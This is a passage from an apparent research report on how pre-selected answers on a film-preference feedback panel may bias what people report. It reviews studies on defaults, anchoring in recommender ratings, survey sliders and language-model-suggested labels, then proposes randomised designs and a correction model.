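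Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a rival account, in which considering an anchor brings supporting evidence to mind. A participant who sees "love" marked for suspense thinks of thrillers she enjoyed, and one who sees "skip" remembers a film that kept him awake. Each then answers honestly, but from a biased sample of memories. This account resembles query theory without the feeling of loss, so the thoughts people listed about the light bulbs fit it well.

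The two accounts imply different remedies. More time or a stronger reason to be accurate may help someone who stops adjusting too early. If the problem is a biased sample of memories, the person needs to look for evidence against the starting value, because extra time may only bring up more memories that support it. Epley and Gilovich found insufficient adjustment mainly with starting values that people came up with themselves, whereas the supporting-evidence account came from studies in which the experimenter supplied the number. The panel's marks fall between these cases, because the software supplies them but calculates them from the participant's own choice.

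### How strong are defaults on average?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, in a meta-analysis. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of people who chose an option was on average 27 percentage points higher when it was the default.

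These figures compare two opposing defaults, one for an option and one against it. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons between a default and a question without one, so their average does not measure how far a pre-selected level moves people from the answers they would give with nothing selected. We cannot estimate that effect by halving the average, because the two defaults may differ in strength, as they did for organ donation.

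The results also vary widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were significantly positive, two were significantly negative and ten were not significant. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average, so the effect in a new setting could easily fall outside it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design suggested that the default was recommended, made it feel like the status quo, or made it easier to keep than to change. Defaults had larger effects when the design suggested a recommendation or the status quo, but ease made no detectable difference. The coders were judging descriptions of experiments rather than what participants thought, and they agreed only moderately on recommendation and ease. The studies also rarely varied how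 hard it was to switch. The null result for ease therefore doesn't rule out that people keep defaults to save effort.

Defaults also had a stronger effect in consumer decisions and a somewhat weaker one in environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold consumer preferences less firmly. If they are right, defaults may influence choices more in the film panel than in the dilemma panel, although choosing a film is only loosely similar to buying a product.

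Even after the researchers accounted for these factors, 92% of the variation reflected real differences. White and colleagues suspect that decision time explains part of it. In their experiments, the same default had a large effect or hardly any, depending on the time limit. If so, an average over many studies would depend on how many of them involved quick decisions. But decision time cannot explain everything. White and colleagues class joining a retirement plan as a slow decision, yet they report that 86% of new employees joined when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

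Publication bias could distort the average too, because journals may reject studies that find no effect. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this, their correction instead added eight hypothetical missing studies with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another replication of a strong effect. A second test showed no clear sign of missing studies, but they urge caution because that test is unreliable when results vary so much.

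In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected a much larger collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, for publication bias. The average effect of nudges fell almost to zero, and the evidence for the category that included defaults was inconclusive. They used different studies and a different method, so their result does not give a corrected value for the earlier estimate of 0.68, but it suggests that 0.68 is more likely to be optimistic than typical.

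Based on the meta-analysis, the pre-selected levels probably have some influence on the film panel's ratings, but we can't estimate how much. The studies compare opting in with opting out, while the panel's task involves sixty ratings on a five-step scale. Experiments on pre-filled labels, ratings and sliders are closer to that task.

### When the proposal is about one's own tastes

A participant knows things about her taste in films that the software does not, such as which ones she enjoyed and which she turned off after ten minutes. She should therefore need less advice than a new employee choosing a pension. She may also consider fewer answers acceptable, which would reduce how far an anchor could move her answer.

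This advantage is smaller when the question is how much a quality matters. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) compared users' rankings of features by importance with the weights learned by a system called OPEN. The paper's analysis indicates that precise weights improve predictions, and it notes that people usually find weights much harder to specify than rankings. The film panel elicits something close to a weight, in words that many participants will never have used about films.

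*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. Length had a particularly large influence on what they rewarded. The general priorities people stated in a survey added no detectable information about how much weight each person gave to length, but their specific requests for shorter or longer responses did. The survey had not asked about length, so this does not directly test how well people know their own preferences. But it suggests that people reveal more about their preferences when they react to something specific. The film panel combines the abstract and the specific by showing abstract labels directly beneath two actual films.

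The mark may be harder to reject than a default someone else picked, because it follows from the participant's own choice. She has just chosen *The Color Purple*, and the panel now marks her as loving emotional depth. Changing the mark may feel like taking back her choice, even if she picked the film for its cast. The mark may also feel more like hers than an arbitrary default would, because she helped produce it.

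Some deference is reasonable, because her choice is evidence about her taste and, if she hasn't seen either film, the software may have more information about their emotional depth than she does. But the mark reflects only that one choice, and she may give it more credit than it deserves if she assumes it comes from a deeper analysis of her.

The practice trials may have encouraged that assumption, because the software told participants whether their judgments of the films were right. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this as a way to familiarize participants with the dimensions. The correct answers presumably came from the model's own scores, since the paper describes no other ratings of the films on these qualities. If so, participants completed five practice trials in which the model's judgment was treated as correct before they saw the same model's judgments about themselves.

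The experiment did not test this inference from its design. The practice could also have had the opposite effect, by making participants more confident in their own use of the scale or by showing them verdicts they found silly. Giving a random half of the participants the same practice without right-or-wrong feedback would show whether the feedback makes people accept more marks.

### What each explanation predicts

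The table below lists what we should expect in panel data if each explanation were the main one. These are deductions, not results from the film or dilemma experiments. An implausible default is a mark that clearly conflicts with the participant's tastes, and a less trusted source is a model that participants have been given a reason to doubt. Response times need particular care because changing a mark takes time, so overrides will look slower even if nobody thinks harder about them.

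| Explanation | Response times | Size of overrides | Implausible defaults | Less trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Quick submissions keep more marks | Small errors remain, but people correct large ones completely | People who read the panel change them; people who don't read it keep them | Little change |
| Implied recommendation | No clear link with speed | Many corrections stop partway, especially on unfamiliar qualities | Little influence, and less trust in later marks | Much weaker influence, possibly reversed |
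| Reference point | No clear link with speed | Corrections stop short, especially when the mark is flattering | Little influence, because few reasons support them | Little change |
| Insufficient adjustment | People who take longer move further from the mark | Corrections stop at the nearest acceptable level | Large corrections that still stop on the near side | Little change |
| Supporting evidence | Extra time helps only if people look for opposing evidence | Corrections stop short | Weaker influence, because few memories fit | Little change |

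## How far do pre-filled answers change what people report?

No group in the film experiment saw a blank panel, so we can only estimate the influence of its defaults from experiments on other tasks. In the closest ones, people rated films, television shows or jokes after seeing the rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. Such systems usually predict how much someone will like an item from that person's ratings and other people's. Surveys with pre-marked answers are also fairly close, because respondents describe themselves, but the marks are usually not based on the individual respondent. The most dramatic results come from people who used a language model to help label other people's words, rather than reporting their own preferences.

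### Ratings of one's own taste

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. In other cases, the system showed a "prediction" that was really the person's earlier rating moved up or down by one point, and people tended to move their new rating in the same direction. They rated toward the displayed number whether or not it was accurate, although they could also detect systems that manipulated their predictions.

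These participants had seen the films and already given an opinion, so knowing their own tastes did not fully protect them from the influence of the number on the screen. But they were rating from memory, and that number may have replaced a rating they had partly forgotten. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate something they had just seen.

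In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars, with half stars allowed. Before rating it, most of them read that a recommender system had predicted they would give the show a certain number of stars. The researchers had made up these predictions, assigning 1.5 stars to some participants and 4.5 to others. A control group saw no number.

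The control group gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. People shown 4.5 before watching gave it 3.48, and people shown 1.5 gave it 2.78. The three-star difference in the numbers shown therefore changed the average rating by 0.70 stars (d = 0.71 standard deviations), or 0.23 stars for each star of difference. Compared with the control group, the low number reduced ratings by 0.44 stars and the high number raised them by 0.26, but only the reduction was statistically significant.

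Some participants saw the number only after the episode, just before they rated it. The gap between the high and low groups was then 0.55 stars, not significantly different from 0.70. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number influences people as they form an answer, rather than changing how they experience the show. This makes the result more relevant to the film panel, whose marks appear only after the participant has chosen.

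Other participants read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. For them, the gap was 0.25 stars and not significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude from this that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and they repeat the conclusion in the journal article that followed, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). Their conclusion would fit the idea that people read a default as advice, but the evidence from the sitcom experiment is weak. The published means and standard deviations imply that the warning reduced the gap by 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance alone could explain the reduction.

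The second experiment used real predictions. For each of 197 people, a recommender system chose a show they had never seen and predicted they would rate it between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Participants saw the actual prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. The researchers then subtracted the actual prediction from each person's rating.

| Prediction on the screen | Average rating minus true prediction |
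|---|---|
| 1.5 stars too high | +0.40 |
| Accurate | +0.13 |
| None | +0.14 |
| 1.5 stars too low | −0.12 |

The high and low groups differed by 0.52 stars, or 0.17 for each star of manipulation. Showing an accurate prediction did not change the average rating, which is reassuring for a panel whose marks are right. Individual ratings could still have shifted if people who liked the show more than predicted came down and people who liked it less went up. The ratings should then have clustered more closely around the predictions, but they did not. The standard deviation was 0.96 with an accurate prediction and 0.94 without one. However, with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of clustering.

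The film panel's marks lean toward the extremes, so it matters whether high and low numbers have equal influence. The results conflict. The low number had more effect in the sitcom experiment, while high and low numbers had about equal effects across the shows in the second experiment. Among the half of the second experiment's participants who watched the same comedy, only the raised prediction made a significant difference. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular shows. If they are right, a pre-selected "love" may influence answers more than "skip" for one quality and less for another.

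### Whether the shift grows with the manipulation

A third experiment tested a range of manipulations on the same people. After rating fifty jokes, 61 participants saw forty more, each with a predicted rating. The system showed ten predictions unchanged and raised or lowered the other thirty by half a star, one star or one and a half stars.

| Change to the prediction, in stars | Average rating minus true prediction |
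|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star of manipulation. The relationship was nearly linear, with no sign that people ignored small errors or rejected large ones within this range. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune demonstration produced almost the same ratio, 0.36.

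The effect varied widely between people. Adomavicius and colleagues calculated each participant's correlation between the manipulation and the rating, which would be 1 if the two moved together perfectly. The correlations averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some participants followed the displayed numbers closely while others ignored them or moved slightly the other way. A single correction applied to everyone's answers would therefore be too strong for some people and too weak for others.

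The pull was about twice as strong for jokes as for television shows. People may think less when rating forty jokes in a row than when rating one show after watching it for at least twenty minutes. If so, the joke result is the better guide to the film panel, which asks for sixty ratings in about ten minutes. But the difference could be partly noise, because the television estimates are imprecise. Their 95% ranges, calculated from the published figures, are about 0.07 to 0.40 for the sitcom experiment and 0.05 to 0.30 for the one with real predictions.

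In the film panel, the viewer who is indifferent to humor and mildly likes action had true levels of 0 for humor and 0.52 for action, while her marks averaged 0.43 and 0.85. If such a pull moved each of her answers 17% of the way from her true level to the mark, her reports would average 0.07 for humor and 0.58 for action. With a pull of 35%, they would average 0.15 and 0.64. The ratio of humor to action would be 0.13 with the smaller pull and 0.23 with the larger, compared with 0 for accurate answers and 0.50 for full acceptance.

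The effect could be stronger on the panel than in the recommender experiments because people can save effort by submitting the model's answer, which requires them to do nothing. Participants in the experiments saw the number but still had to enter a rating themselves. The effect could also be weaker, because people may dismiss a mark that is obviously wrong. The researchers moved real predictions by at most 1.5 stars, whereas a "love" mark is two steps from "indifferent" and four from "skip".

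Adomavicius and colleagues also note that two customers who give the same rating after seeing different predictions may have very different preferences. On the film panel, a participant who submits "like" for humor after seeing "love" probably enjoys comedy less than one who submits "like" after seeing "skip". The software records 0.52 for both and could distinguish them only by using the original mark as well as the submitted one.

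### Survey answers with a starting value

Recommender experiments show people a number beside an empty scale, while some surveys mark an answer on the scale itself. *Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, 2020) tested default answers and incentives in questions about well-being and health. Without defaults, the data were good and incentives made no difference. With defaults, incentives reduced the bias in answers about subjective well-being because participants put in more effort. Incentives did not change answers to the health questions, with or without defaults.

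The well-being result suggests that people keep a default at least partly to save effort, even when they are describing their own lives. Defaults affected answers to health and well-being questions differently, so relying on a single figure for the default effect is risky. People may be surer of facts about their health than of how satisfied they are. If that is the reason for the difference, "how much do you value emotional depth?" seems closer to a well-being question than to a health question.

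Many web surveys use sliders, which are scales with a handle that respondents drag to their answer. Greenbook, a market-research publication, describes a problem with where the handle starts. If it starts at 4 on a seven-point scale and a respondent leaves it there, the researcher cannot tell whether the respondent chose 4 or skipped the question. Similarly, a respondent who leaves a pre-filled answer unchanged may agree with it or may only have accepted it.

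Greenbook's own study required respondents to move the handle before they could record an answer. Even those who wanted to give the starting value had to drag the handle away and back. Answers still depended significantly on where the handle started. A trade article is weak evidence, but because nobody could submit the starting value by doing nothing, the influence must have come at least partly from people who had moved the handle, as anchoring would predict.

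*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) provides better evidence that starting positions matter. In experiments within two web surveys of University of Trento students, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents, the initial position of the slider's handle affected the answers.

The effect of the starting position also seems to depend on the number of points on the scale. *Where Should I Start?* (Liu and Conrad, 2019) tested different starting positions, including the midpoint, which designers often assume is unbiased. On 101-point scales, more respondents gave the starting value as their answer when the slider handle began at a round position such as 25, 50 or 75. On 21-point and five-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect.

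The null result on the five-point scale is the best evidence here against a large default effect on the film panel, which also has five steps. The result makes sense if people stop adjusting when they reach an acceptable answer. On a 101-point scale, a respondent may be equally comfortable with anything from 60 to 75, so where she stops in that range can depend on where she starts. With five labeled steps, she may find only one acceptable, and would then stop there wherever she started.

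But a survey slider starts in the same position for everyone, chosen by the designer, so respondents have no reason to treat it as information about themselves, whereas they might treat the film panel's marks that way. The slider result is therefore evidence against saved effort and insufficient adjustment being major influences on a five-step scale, but it provides little evidence about whether people would follow a mark they take as personal advice. In the television and joke experiments, such advice influenced people's ratings on a scale of one to five stars.

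### When a pre-filled answer reduces error

In some surveys, interviewers question the same people every year and remind them of their previous answers. An interviewer may say that a respondent worked as a nurse a year ago and ask whether this is still true. This technique, called dependent interviewing, helps because people describe an unchanged situation differently from year to year. Someone who calls herself a nurse in one interview and a care manager in the next may appear in the data to have changed jobs. If the interviewer reminds her of her earlier answer, she can confirm that her job is the same.

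The same reminder can cause errors when it is wrong. In 2015, Johannes Eggs and Annette Jäckle reported on a German survey that had mistakenly given some respondents false information about their earlier receipt of welfare benefits. They compared the answers with administrative records and found that a large share of these respondents had confirmed the false information. People with complicated benefit histories were more likely to do so, which suggests that difficulty remembering played a part.

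A pre-filled answer can improve or damage the data, depending on how often it is right and how well people can recognize an error. Dependent interviewing has an advantage on both counts because the earlier answer came from the respondent herself and usually concerns a fact she can recall. The film panel's mark has neither advantage, since it comes from a single choice and concerns a taste the panelist may never have put into words.

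Pre-filling could make panel answers somewhat less noisy. A viewer who mildly likes humor might waver between "like" and "indifferent" on a blank panel, and pre-selecting "like" would make her answers more consistent. But this would improve accuracy only if "like" was the better answer. Pre-selecting "love" could make her answers just as consistent while moving them away from her taste.

### Labels suggested by a language model

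Developers and social scientists often need people to label texts, for example to mark which comments express distrust of vaccines. Language models can now propose the labels, so people only have to review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how such proposals change the labels people submit.

The study mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five online workers read each excerpt and marked which of twenty themes it contained, such as "getting back to normal" or "mistrust or skepticism". Most workers handled twenty excerpts. A control group worked without help, while three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had proposed. One saw them as a line of text after the excerpt, another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and the third saw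 the suggested answers highlighted in the form.

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested themes the workers had also applied, varying how many of the five workers had to agree. The ranges below cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Workers who applied a suggested theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
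| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The group with highlighted answers had the highest figure for all five workers, 38%, so the way an interface displays a suggestion can change how many people adopt it. But even a plain line of text raised the three-of-five figure from 40% to more than 80%. An interface that printed its inference beside a blank scale might therefore still influence the answers considerably.

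The highlighted group is the closest to the film panel, but the two may differ. On the film panel, the mark is the answer unless the participant changes it. Schroeder and colleagues call the highlighted group's labels both "pre-filled" and "pre-highlighted", and describe a colored highlight that drew attention to the suggested answer. It is unclear whether a worker who did nothing would have submitted the highlighted labels or left them out.

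The film panel also has no majority vote. To compare it with this experiment, we would want to know how often a single worker applied a suggested theme. The published figures give a range for this rate, because the average share of workers who applied a theme equals the average of five percentages: the shares of themes that at least one, two, three, four and all five workers applied. The table gives the last three, and the first two must lie between the three-of-five figure and 100%.

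By this calculation, a single worker applied between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's themes without seeing them, and between 65% and 78% after seeing them. The increase for an individual was therefore between 11 and 48 percentage points. The rise of more than 40 points in the majority vote may overstate the effect on one person, because a majority vote can amplify a modest shift in individual answers.

The suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 seconds with suggestions as text, and 66 seconds with highlighted answers. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, so we cannot conclude that the suggestions themselves slowed people down. Highlighting seemed to save some time over a line of text. If the film panel's defaults work similarly, pre-selecting a level may take people less effort than reading the model's inference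 and entering an answer, but not necessarily less than filling in a blank panel.

Workers with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They did no better or worse on simple test questions, which had a failure rate of 11.6% across all groups. Many therefore seem to have read the excerpts and still found the suggestions convincing, so the influence cannot be fully explained by people no longer reading. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

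Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama instead of GPT-4. The three-of-five figure was 65%, lower than with GPT-4 but still well above the 40% overlap between GPT-4's suggestions and the control group. They also tested text suggestions on conversations from Boston, and again workers did not become faster. The preprint reports 410 workers in total, while their conference abstract reports 350. The lower number fits 7,000 annotations at twenty per person. Since some workers completed fewer than twenty, the higher number may include people who did only part of the task.

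### How suggestions change the results of an analysis

The extra labels changed what a researcher would conclude about how often speakers based decisions on data. In the control group, a majority of workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in only four of the 200 excerpts. In the group shown GPT-4's suggestions as text, a majority found it in 19. The theme went from the rarest of three personal reasons for vaccination decisions to a tie for second place.

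The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Researchers often score a model against human labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the control group's, and 0.79 when they compared the same labels with those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

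The increase varied widely between themes. For "health education and support", the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while for discussion of the post-pandemic future it stayed at 0.81. Suggestions could change little where people and GPT-4 already agreed. For the film panel, defaults may therefore be harmless for some preference dimensions and seriously misleading for others, and an average across all ten would hide the difference.

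In 2011, Adomavicius and colleagues, citing Cosley and colleagues, noted that displaying a recommender system's predictions can pull users' ratings toward those predictions. The predictions then look more accurate when checked against the ratings. A film panel would have the same flaw if it counted pre-filled marks that people left unchanged as correct inferences.

The higher acceptance rate shows that the suggestions influenced people, but we need other evidence to tell whether the new answers were better or worse. The 40% figure may not have been correct, because the themes were subjective and the workers agreed only to a low or moderate degree when they labeled without help. Some of them may have overlooked a theme until GPT-4 suggested it, in which case the suggestion improved the label.

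Labeling a stranger's remarks also differs from reporting one's own taste. The worker has to apply someone else's definitions to someone else's words, so it is reasonable to consider a second opinion. The viewer knows more about her own taste and may resist a suggestion that the worker would accept. The labeling experiment makes it plausible that people adopt many of a model's suggestions while reading carefully, but its percentages cannot be used as estimates for the film panel.

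### Agreement among people who saw the same suggestion

Researchers often treat agreement between people as a sign that their labels are reliable. If several people label a text separately and give the same answer, the text itself probably led them to it. This reasoning fails when they have all seen the same suggestion, because the suggestion may have caused the agreement.

A suggested answer can make workers agree more often without helping them understand the material any better. Suppose two workers each have a 50% chance of applying a theme to an ambiguous excerpt. If they decide independently, they agree half of the time. Now suppose both see a suggestion to apply the theme, and each has a 50% chance of following it and otherwise decides as before. Each then applies the theme 75% of the time, and they agree in 62.5% of cases. If they follow the suggestion 80% of the time, they agree in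 82% of cases.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people label social media comments about the housing market. The labels covered how concerned each commenter was, which factors the commenter said affected affordability, and what the commenter said made the situation better or worse. People worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. Agreement among them was much higher in the second round. They also used some labels more or less often than before and combined them differently.

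The language model's labels did not shift similarly between the rounds, which makes it less likely that the comments in the second round were simply different. Practice could still be a cause, because the annotators were more experienced by then, and people often agree more as they learn to apply a set of labels. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups. The two experiments together make a strong case that suggestions make people's labels more alike. Francis and colleagues describe this as an erosion of human subjectivity, since differences between annotators can reflect real differences in how people understand a text.

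The purpose of asking about preferences is to learn about such differences. The film panel's marks depend only on the choice, so two participants who pick the same film, one for its jokes and the other for its cast, will see the same three marks. If both submit them unchanged, the data will show the same reasons for both. A preference model fitted to many such participants could underestimate how much people with similar choices differ, and the similarity of their answers would look like evidence that the panel works.

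### How the measured effects compare

The table lists the studies by how close their tasks are to the film panel, closest first. It does not rank the effects by size because the studies used different units and tasks.

| Task | What people saw first | Measured effect | Main difference from the film panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films again (Cosley and colleagues) | Their own earlier rating, moved by one point | Ratings tended to move in the same direction | People were recalling a rating they had already given |
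| Rating a sitcom (Adomavicius and colleagues) | A made-up prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars | 0.23 stars per star of difference | One rating per person, with no answer pre-selected |
| Rating a new television show (Adomavicius and colleagues) | A real prediction, sometimes altered | 0.17 stars per star of manipulation | One rating per person, with no answer pre-selected |
| Rating jokes (Adomavicius and colleagues) | Real predictions, most of them altered | 0.35 stars per star of manipulation | Ratings of items, not of how much a quality matters |
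| Well-being questions (Baillon) | A default answer | A bias that incentives reduced | No model's inference from a choice |
| Survey sliders (Maineri and colleagues; Liu and Conrad) | A handle at different starting positions | Answers changed in the student surveys; no consistent effect on five-point scales | The starting position was not personal advice |
| Labeling conversations (Schroeder and colleagues) | Themes suggested by GPT-4 | Majority overlap rose from 40% to 81–87% | People judged someone else's words |
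| Labeling housing comments (Francis and colleagues) | Labels from a language model | Much higher agreement and different label frequencies | People judged someone else's words, with no separate control group |

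## How can agreement be told apart from mere acceptance?

The most obvious measure is the override rate, the share of pre-selected levels that participants change. A low rate could mean that these levels are usually right, or that participants rarely look at them. If participants who read a panel keep the levels they agree with and change the rest, the three situations in the table produce the same override rate.

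| Marks that are right | Panels submitted unread | Marks changed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% |

A low rate of changes would be somewhat suspicious on the film panel, which tends to mark extreme levels. If real viewers care about only two or three of the ten qualities, as the simulated ones did, an attentive viewer should change more than two thirds of the marks. A rate of 20% would then suggest that viewers were accepting many marks they did not agree with. But it could also mean that real viewers have more strong tastes than the simulated ones, and the rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

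The correlation between the marked level and the submitted level has a similar problem, because both depend on the viewer's taste. Someone who loves comedy tends to pick the funnier film, so the software usually marks "love" for humor, and she would usually report "love" on any panel. Suppose half of all viewers love humor, half would rather skip it, and each viewer follows this taste in 90% of choices. If the films differ enough in humor to trigger an extreme mark, the mark matches the viewer's true level 90% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The correlation would be just as high if the software calculated the levels without showing them to anyone.

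This is an example of confounding, where a third factor, here the participant's taste, affects both things the researcher is comparing. To measure the default's influence, the researcher has to vary the default independently of the participant's taste.

### Experiments that separate the two

The most direct test is to give a random group of participants a blank panel. The software still calculates the level it would have marked, but only logs it. Suppose 35% of answers on the blank panel match this hidden level, while 75% of answers on the ordinary panel match the displayed one. If nobody avoids a level because it is marked, the 40-percentage-point difference is acceptance without agreement, which accounts for more than half of all accepted marks.

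This comparison depends on people answering both panels with equal care, which they may not do because the blank one takes more work. It also gives a group rate but doesn't identify the individuals who would have answered differently. Researchers should make the comparison separately for each hidden level, since the upward pull of "love" and the downward pull of "skip" could otherwise cancel out in the average.

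Randomising the default lets us measure its pull on people's reports without using a blank panel. The software calculates the usual level, then moves it one step up or down at random. The people shown the higher level and those shown the lower one have the same tastes on average, so a difference between the two groups' reports must come from the shift. Applying the result to the ordinary panel assumes that people respond to a shifted default as they would to an unshifted one.

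Showing participants the same item again with a different default can reveal which of them the default influences. The second panel should refer to the participant's original choice, because a new choice could change the mark by itself. Some participants should see the same default twice, since people also change their answers for other reasons. If 25% change their answer when the default stays the same and 45% do when it changes, the new default accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 45%. Participants who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would hide some of the default's influence.

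*Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* finds that the values implied by people's first and second answers about willingness to pay are highly correlated but not identical. *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper, 2005) describes a survey on the Exxon Valdez oil spill in which a follow-up question lowered the median value. Researchers should therefore randomise which default comes first.

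Jiang and Wang (2018), in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, used repetition to reduce anchoring. They asked graduate students whether a robot or a human should pick up an item in a warehouse, and adjusted the robot's chance of success until the student liked both options equally. They approached this point from each side in turn and averaged the results. The method assumes that people stop too early by similar amounts in both directions. On the film panel, averaging answers given after "love" and "like" would not help much, because both marks could pull the answer upward.

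The fourth test includes a few deliberately implausible defaults, such as "love" for family-friendly content for a participant who has said she avoids children's films. If 12% of participants accept such defaults, roughly 12% of panels probably go unread. This assumes that everyone who reads an implausible default rejects it, and that people read these panels as often as the others. Researchers learn little from the test about people who read a plausible default and let it persuade them. They should also use the test sparingly, because obvious mistakes may make participants distrust later defaults.

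### Estimating the pull

Contingent valuation surveys ask what people would pay for things without a market price, such as cleaner air. An interviewer might ask whether a respondent would pay $50 for a program, and then ask about $100 if the answer is yes or $25 if it is no. *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning* (Herriges and Shogren, 1996) proposed a model of anchoring in which the first amount influences the second answer. As Alberini and colleagues explain, the value behind the second answer in this model is a weighted average of the respondent's original value and the first amount.

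For the feedback panel, the same idea gives

report = (1 − g) × own level + g × default

The "own level" is the answer the participant would have given on a blank panel. If g is 0, the default has no influence, and if g is 1, the report equals the default.

In Herriges and Shogren's model, the first answer is free of anchoring. The film panel has no such answer, because the mark is there before the participant responds. *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up* (Lechner, Rozan and Laisney, 2003) describes a closer case, in which respondents change their valuation when they see the first amount, before they answer. A single report from the panel therefore leaves two unknowns, the participant's own level and g. Randomising the default makes it possible to estimate both for a group.

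Let "skip" be −2, "not into" −1, "indifferent" 0, "like" 1 and "love" 2. The software would normally mark "like" for humor, but it moves the mark at random to "love" for half of the participants and to "indifferent" for the rest. The first group's reports average 1.1 and the second group's average 0.5. Since the groups have the same average own level, that part of the equation drops out when we subtract one average from the other:

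1.1 − 0.5 = g × (2 − 0), so g = 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.30

We can then rearrange the equation to remove the estimated pull from a report:

own level = (report − g × default) ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose a participant sees "love" marked for humor on five panels and submits "love" twice and "like" three times. Her average report is 1.4, and the corrected value is (1.4 − 0.3 × 2) ÷ 0.7 = 1.14.

The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.7 makes the error 43% larger, before counting the uncertainty in g. Similarly, earlier studies of contingent valuation found that correcting for anchoring removed the precision that follow-up questions should add. Flachaire and Hollard, in *Controlling starting-point bias in double-bounded contingent valuation surveys*, propose a correction that they say avoids this loss.

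The film panel has an advantage over those surveys because it records a position on a scale. A yes-or-no answer only shows whether a respondent's value is above or below some amount, so researchers have to assume how values are distributed across the population. In simulations by Alberini and colleagues, a common test for anchoring often missed it, and falsely detected it when the assumed distribution was wrong. Comparing average reports between randomised groups requires no such assumption.

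The weighted average assumes that a default twice as far away shifts the answer twice as much, but the joke experiment supports this only for fairly small changes. Testing defaults at several distances would show whether the effect weakens when the default becomes hard to believe.

On the affirm-or-remove panel, a general habit of agreeing could be mistaken for the influence of a particular default. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation*, modeled this habit, known as yea-saying, separately from anchoring. They found strong anchoring but no significant yea-saying in their survey about air quality in Taiwan. A researcher could check for the habit by showing opposite statements to two random groups. If 70% affirm "You love humor intensity" and 55% affirm "You prefer to skip humor intensity", at least 25% would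 affirm whichever statement they were shown.

### What happens at the ends of the scale

The example started from "like", which leaves room to move the mark in both directions. If it had started from "love", the software could not move the mark any higher, so half the participants would see "love" and the other half "like". With a true g of 0.30, this clipping would reduce the difference between the group averages from 0.6 to 0.3. A researcher who still divided by the intended two steps would estimate g at 0.15, half its true value.

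Dividing by the distance between the marks that participants actually saw solves this problem, but a one-step comparison is less precise. Since most of the film panel's marks are probably extreme, an experiment could instead draw some defaults at random from the whole scale. This would create larger differences, but also more implausible marks.

Correcting individual answers can produce impossible values. A participant who submits "love" after seeing "like" gets (2 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7 = 2.43, although the scale ends at 2. Reducing all such results to 2 would bias the group's average downward, so researchers should correct the average first. Individual answers are also limited to whole numbers. The model predicts 0.3 for a participant whose own level is "indifferent" and who sees "like", but she can only submit 0 or 1.

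The film panel's algorithm does not space the levels evenly. In the normal-curve example, "like" is worth 0.52 and "love" 1.28. A researcher who wants to correct the feedback prior should therefore estimate g from these recorded values, not from the numbers −2 to 2.

### Unread marks and partial corrections

A g of 0.30 could mean that every participant moves 30% of the way to the default, or that 30% accept the mark unread while everyone else ignores it. The table shows what could happen when the panel marks "love" in a group whose own levels average 0.70.

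| Submitted level | Blank panel | "Love" marked, 30% accept it unread | "Love" marked, some correct it only partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 20% | 44% | 20% |
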